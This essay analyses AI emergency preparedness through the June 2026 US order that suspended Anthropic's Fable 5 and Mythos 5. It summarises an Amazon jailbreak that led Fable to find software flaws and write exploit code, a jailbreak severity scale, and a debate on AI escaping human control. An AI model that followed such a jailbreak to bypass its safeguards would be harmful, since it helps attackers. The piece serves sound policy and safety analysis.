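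Companies are also rehearsing for catastrophes. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have worked through scenarios in which an AI system damages banks, communications or power supplies. OpenAI confirmed that it holds such exercises and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. One topic is how to educate Congress after a major incident, though it would be more useful for companies to do this beforehand. Congress may learn about the risks sooner, because a senator plans a hearing in January on tests in which four chatbots helped government auditors plan attacks (Carey, 2026, in *GAO*).

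### Eighteen days in June

The American government had to improvise in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a few trusted partners who used it to defend software.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, which the order had not required.

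Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The department used export controls, which normally govern what companies may sell abroad. They were a poor fit for the problem, because if the danger was that a criminal could get round Fable's safeguards, an order aimed at foreigners would have left American criminals with access.

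According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

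If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, so removing Fable protected almost nobody. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and its first statement mentioned only minor, known flaws, while the attack code appeared in the later account. But the comparison with weaker models is the right test, because it measures uplift over tools attackers already have, and outsiders could repeat it. Anthropic also reports that government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

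Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration's reason was that hostile actors might jailbreak the models and escape the safeguards. He also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Officials may have felt they had tried persuasion first.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to a group of more than 100 American companies and agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restrictions after 18 days, writing that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Customers could use Fable again the next day.

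By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and sends them to an older model. The targeted fix that ended the episode might have been possible without taking the models away from everyone, including people using Mythos 5 for defence.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on what it adds to existing tools. It might score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic describes it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. If a government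 had had such a scale in June, it could have asked for these scores before choosing a remedy.

### How being unprepared invites overreaction

Leicht and Phillips-Robins treat the events of June as a warning that officials who have only one drastic tool may use it too readily, and that they may have no tool at all for some dangers.

They think the overreaction built up over several weeks. After Mythos Preview appeared in April, some officials proposed strict licences, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested requiring companies to prove a model safe before release, as with a new drug. In early June the White House chose a voluntary process instead. Less than two weeks later it shut down Anthropic's models and blocked the public release of OpenAI's newest one, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

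They give open-weight models and chip exports as examples of cases where no tool exists, because nobody can recall published weights or chips that have already left the country. They expect security agencies to fill the gap because these agencies already have experts and powers they can use. But the agencies also tend to be secretive and have little experience regulating domestic business. Open-weight models look especially exposed to a ban, since that may be the only option a frightened president hears if no civilian agency has a trusted way to test them.

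Improvised rules may also reduce the warning governments get. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call a system that regulates whatever officials happen to notice "governance by streetlight". A company that remembers what happened to Fable may hesitate to report a dangerous biological ability it discovers in its next model. Defenders would then lose months they badly need.

This is a good argument for clear procedures, but the events in June support it only in part. The government already had a testing centre and a ten-day-old order that set up voluntary reviews before release, yet it still resorted to a ban. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also mention frequent clashes between Anthropic and the administration, which no emergency plan would have resolved. Preparation can also make a crackdown easier, because a government that has drafted a licensing system is more likely to use it. The safest preparations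 give officials more options between a ban and doing nothing, such as testing a reported jailbreak within a day or requiring a specific repair.

They recommend giving CAISI more staff and developing tests for open-weight models that assume users will remove the safeguards. Anthropic's position is closer to theirs than its complaint about the order might suggest. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that sets out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. It has also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

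### False alarms, present harms and lasting powers

Most warnings of a rare disaster will be false. If the chance of a disaster is 0.3 per cent a year and a warning system gives one false alarm a year, officials will respond to more than 300 false alarms for every real emergency. Even at 1.25 per cent, they would respond to 80. They may learn to ignore the warnings.

The cost of these alarms belongs in c. Suppose a programme prevents $2.1 billion of expected loss a year, costs $500 million to run, and has no everyday benefits. If each false alarm costs $1 billion, one every two years raises the programme's total annual cost to $1 billion, and it is still worthwhile. Two a year raise the total to $2.5 billion, which exceeds the loss it prevents. The best remedy is to make the first response cheap and reversible. Officials can telephone the developer, repeat the test and warn the likely targets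 before withdrawing the model from any users. Delaying withdrawal does little harm when an attacker would still need weeks of preparation, but it could be a serious mistake when an agent is already inside a power company's network.

Another objection is that planning for catastrophes draws attention away from present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI develops as they expect, discrimination, job losses and the concentration of power matter far more than catastrophes do. The AI Futures Project answers that at the main AI conferences, papers on topics such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. Even if that ratio is right, misalignment means AI systems having the wrong goals, so the ratio is weak evidence of how money is divided between preventing deliberate misuse and reducing present harms.

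Many measures against misuse help with both current threats and sudden jumps in AI capabilities, so preparing for one conflicts with preparing for the other less than it seems. For example, a hospital that can restore its records from a backup is better protected against today's criminals and against a future attack on the whole country. The conflict is greater for a stockpile or a specialist AI emergency unit, which may do nothing useful for years. Those need a stronger case, and a government should compare them with other ways to spend the same money.

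Better defences might also encourage developers to take more risks. A company that has promised to keep the added risk below a limit could point to a new vaccine programme and release a more dangerous model without breaking its promise. Even a modest increase in risk can cancel the benefit of the defences. If preparations prevent 20 per cent of the expected loss, but developers respond by releasing models that are 25 per cent riskier, the expected loss returns to its original level (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Governments can reduce this danger by requiring developers to show that their safeguards are good enough without counting defences that others have paid for. The rule would be hard to apply strictly, because developers can't estimate the risk accurately without considering whether a vaccine exists.

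Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. The June order ended after 18 days, which is some reassurance, but the government has shown that it can remove a model without publishing its evidence. Bove thinks the threat of another shutdown could complicate Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may give in to demands that have nothing to do with safety. Congress could require any such order to expire within weeks unless officials publish a reason and a court agrees to extend it. Those limits are easier to write before an attack than after one, which is another reason to prepare early.

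### What the two camps agreed and still dispute

In April 2025, members of the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect much slower change, published *AI as Normal Technology*. At a workshop that July, some of the authors looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. In November they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, working from a first draft by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini.

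Several of the statement's eleven points are preparations. Both teams want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers. Both want governments to employ people who understand AI well enough to evaluate models and to coordinate defences that AI companies can't build themselves. They also agree that spreading AI through the economy can help defenders.

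Their agreement about secrecy is the most relevant to sudden jumps. The *AI 2027* team thinks AI that does AI research could bring an explosion of new abilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to slow progress. But both teams say that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that the public should learn quickly about capabilities, incidents and test results. A disclosure rule would therefore be worth having under either view, even though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the explosion will happen.

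None of the eleven points endorses licences or a ban on open-weight models. The teams agreed on measures that are cheap or useful in any future, as the condition for preparing would lead us to expect from people with very different values of q. Their agreement is weaker evidence for defences against misuse than for transparency, since much of the statement concerns AI systems that might escape human control.

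The two sides still differ over how far ahead to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have planned for factories but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They see little use in planning for whatever follows the future they describe, and expect to understand it better when it is closer.

The AI Futures Project replies that people regularly regret this kind of delay. Its examples include climate change, government debt, antibiotic resistance and housing shortages in big cities, all of which would have been easier to deal with decades ago. It accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and that early action is more likely to be wasted, but thinks some simple precautions are still worthwhile.

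A large loss can matter even if it is decades away. If a government discounts future costs by 3 per cent a year, a $1 trillion disaster in 50 years counts as about $228 billion today. The share of the loss that today's preparations would prevent, r, shrinks faster than the discounted loss does, because nobody knows what the attack or the defence will look like. That favours general preparations over specific ones. A well-staffed public health agency will probably still be useful in 50 years, whereas a stockpile of today's respirators will have perished.

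For deliberate misuse, much of the dispute about distant risks can wait, because AI can already help with hacking and may soon help with biological attacks. The two sides disagree more immediately about what to do when a measure would help in one future and hurt in another. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open releases now and be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies' own models unrestricted, but it would give much more weight to the chance of catastrophe. A government can change course by cancelling a subsidy or a testing rule, but it can't take back model weights that somebody has already published.
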